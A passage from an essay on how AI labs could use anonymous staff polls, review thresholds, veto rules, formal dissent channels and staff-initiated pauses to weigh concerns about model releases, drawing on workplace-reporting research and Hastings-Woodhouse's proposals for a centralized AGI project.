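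The published result should define the roster and give the exact question and the date. A count of five out of sixteen means little unless readers know whether the sixteen were the model's safety testers or whoever happened to be in the office.

### Advice, trigger or vote

People answer a poll with its consequences in mind. The least demanding use of the count is to advise executives or directors, who then decide as they please. Raising the count from 5 to 6 probably changes nothing, so there is little to gain from lying. Someone who is only mildly concerned might still say yes to make sure management takes notice. A false alarm takes up an hour or two of discussion. But if several releases go well after similar warnings, directors may stop paying attention, even though a good outcome doesn't prove the warning was foolish.

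A lab could instead promise to review a release whenever the count reaches a certain number. That makes the poll harder to ignore, but the choice of number matters a great deal. Suppose that when a release is fine, each of the sixteen has a 10% chance of saying yes anyway, through caution or misunderstanding. When there is a real problem, each has a 40% chance of noticing it and saying yes. If they judge independently, the results are:

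| Yes answers needed for a review | Chance of reviewing a sound release | Chance of reviewing a flawed one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 7% | 93% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 67% |

A threshold of four seems sensible only if people don't answer strategically. If three of the sixteen oppose every release and always say yes, one more yes from the other thirteen is enough to trigger a review. The chance of reviewing a sound release then rises from 7% to about 75%. Strategic answers can also make reviews less likely, when researchers who have doubts say no to avoid spending a week on one.

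The harm from a false alarm depends on what the review involves. Boudreau and colleagues warn that the consequences of a report also affect who is tempted to make a false one. A worker who wants a supervisor's job gains little if a report only sends the supervisor to a training seminar, but would gain more if reports affected promotions. They draw on a theoretical model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, which suggests starting with mild consequences and enough noise for people to feel safe, then making the consequences more serious while keeping the protection the same. A lab could likewise treat its first few counts as advice and attach a review later, once it knows what ordinary results look like.

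A trigger also misses problems that only one or two people can see. Among garment teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second, so a rule that required two complaints would have missed most of those cases. Similarly, only one person may know about a dangerous flaw in a model if only one specialist ran the relevant test. A trigger therefore shouldn't replace a channel in which a single report is enough.

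If the vote is binding, so that nine yes answers can stop a release, people who stand to gain from the outcome through their shares or their own projects have a much stronger reason to answer insincerely. Managers would have a strong motive to influence who is on the roster and to lobby people before the poll. A mistaken result could delay a useful product, and any security improvements it contains, for months.

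A veto rule is the most sensitive to error. If each of sixteen people has a 2% chance of objecting for a bad reason, they will block a sound release about 28% of the time. A hundred people would block it 87% of the time. The anonymous veto network would make such a rule technically easy to run, but nobody would know who had blocked the release or what would satisfy them.

### Formal dissent and pauses

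*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers more developed proposals for giving staff some power over such decisions. The proposals are for a hypothetical case in which the US government has taken over the development of AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. Companies have much the same problem of getting warnings from technical staff to the top.

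One proposal is a formal dissent channel, modelled on those at several American government agencies. Some agencies only make sure that leaders hear about a disagreement, but Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a process that has to resolve it, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. An employee there can submit a technical objection to a three-person panel, ideally made up of experts from outside the employee's chain of command. Employees who want anonymity could have a surrogate argue for them, and those who lose could appeal. Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, even at agencies that forbid retaliation.

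A surrogate would supply much of what a count lacks by explaining the objection, showing evidence and taking questions back to the person who raised it. But the surrogate knows who that person is, so the arrangement is confidential rather than anonymous. A lab could use a count to show how many people share a concern, and also have a surrogate present the reasons of anyone willing to confide in them.

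Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run, the process that builds a model, if they suspect an extreme and imminent danger. They would contact a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the order. Within about an hour, the staff member might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams. If the danger seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

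Other industries already do something like this. Workers on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to stop the line when they see a problem, and many construction and manufacturing firms let employees halt dangerous work. Colleagues can usually see who pulled the cord, and they can inspect the fault together.

Someone could sabotage the project by abusing the power to pause it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this and describes a weaker version, in which staff may only request a pause and a review team has to answer quickly. The right choice depends on how fast a dangerous model could get out of control. An ordinary public release rarely has to be stopped within minutes, so the weaker version seems adequate for most decisions a staff poll would cover. Five yes answers could count as a request for a pause.

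Under either version, the board of technical experts would make the final decision. A supermajority would have to accept the evidence that a model was safe before development moved to the next stage. Staff could start a pause but couldn't keep it going by themselves.

Leaving the final decision with named people has advantages. Executives and directors may have information that most researchers lack, such as a warning from a government, a security breach or the terms of a contract. They can also weigh how a delay would affect the rest of the company. If a release goes wrong, a court or regulator can ask them what they knew and why they went ahead, which it couldn't ask nine anonymous voters. Executives could also blame the vote for a decision they disliked.

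Accountability works only if somebody holds the executives to account, which is hard to do if they can ignore a count without saying so. Executives also usually have more to gain from a release than anyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, an organisation's incentives will favour the people least worried about risk.

A lab could therefore leave the release decision with the people who make it now, but require a written reply if the count reaches an agreed number. Before the release, the chief executive would have to tell the board and everyone on the roster what the company had checked and why it was going ahead or waiting. The same sixteen people could then answer one more question: "Does this reply deal with your main concern about the release?"
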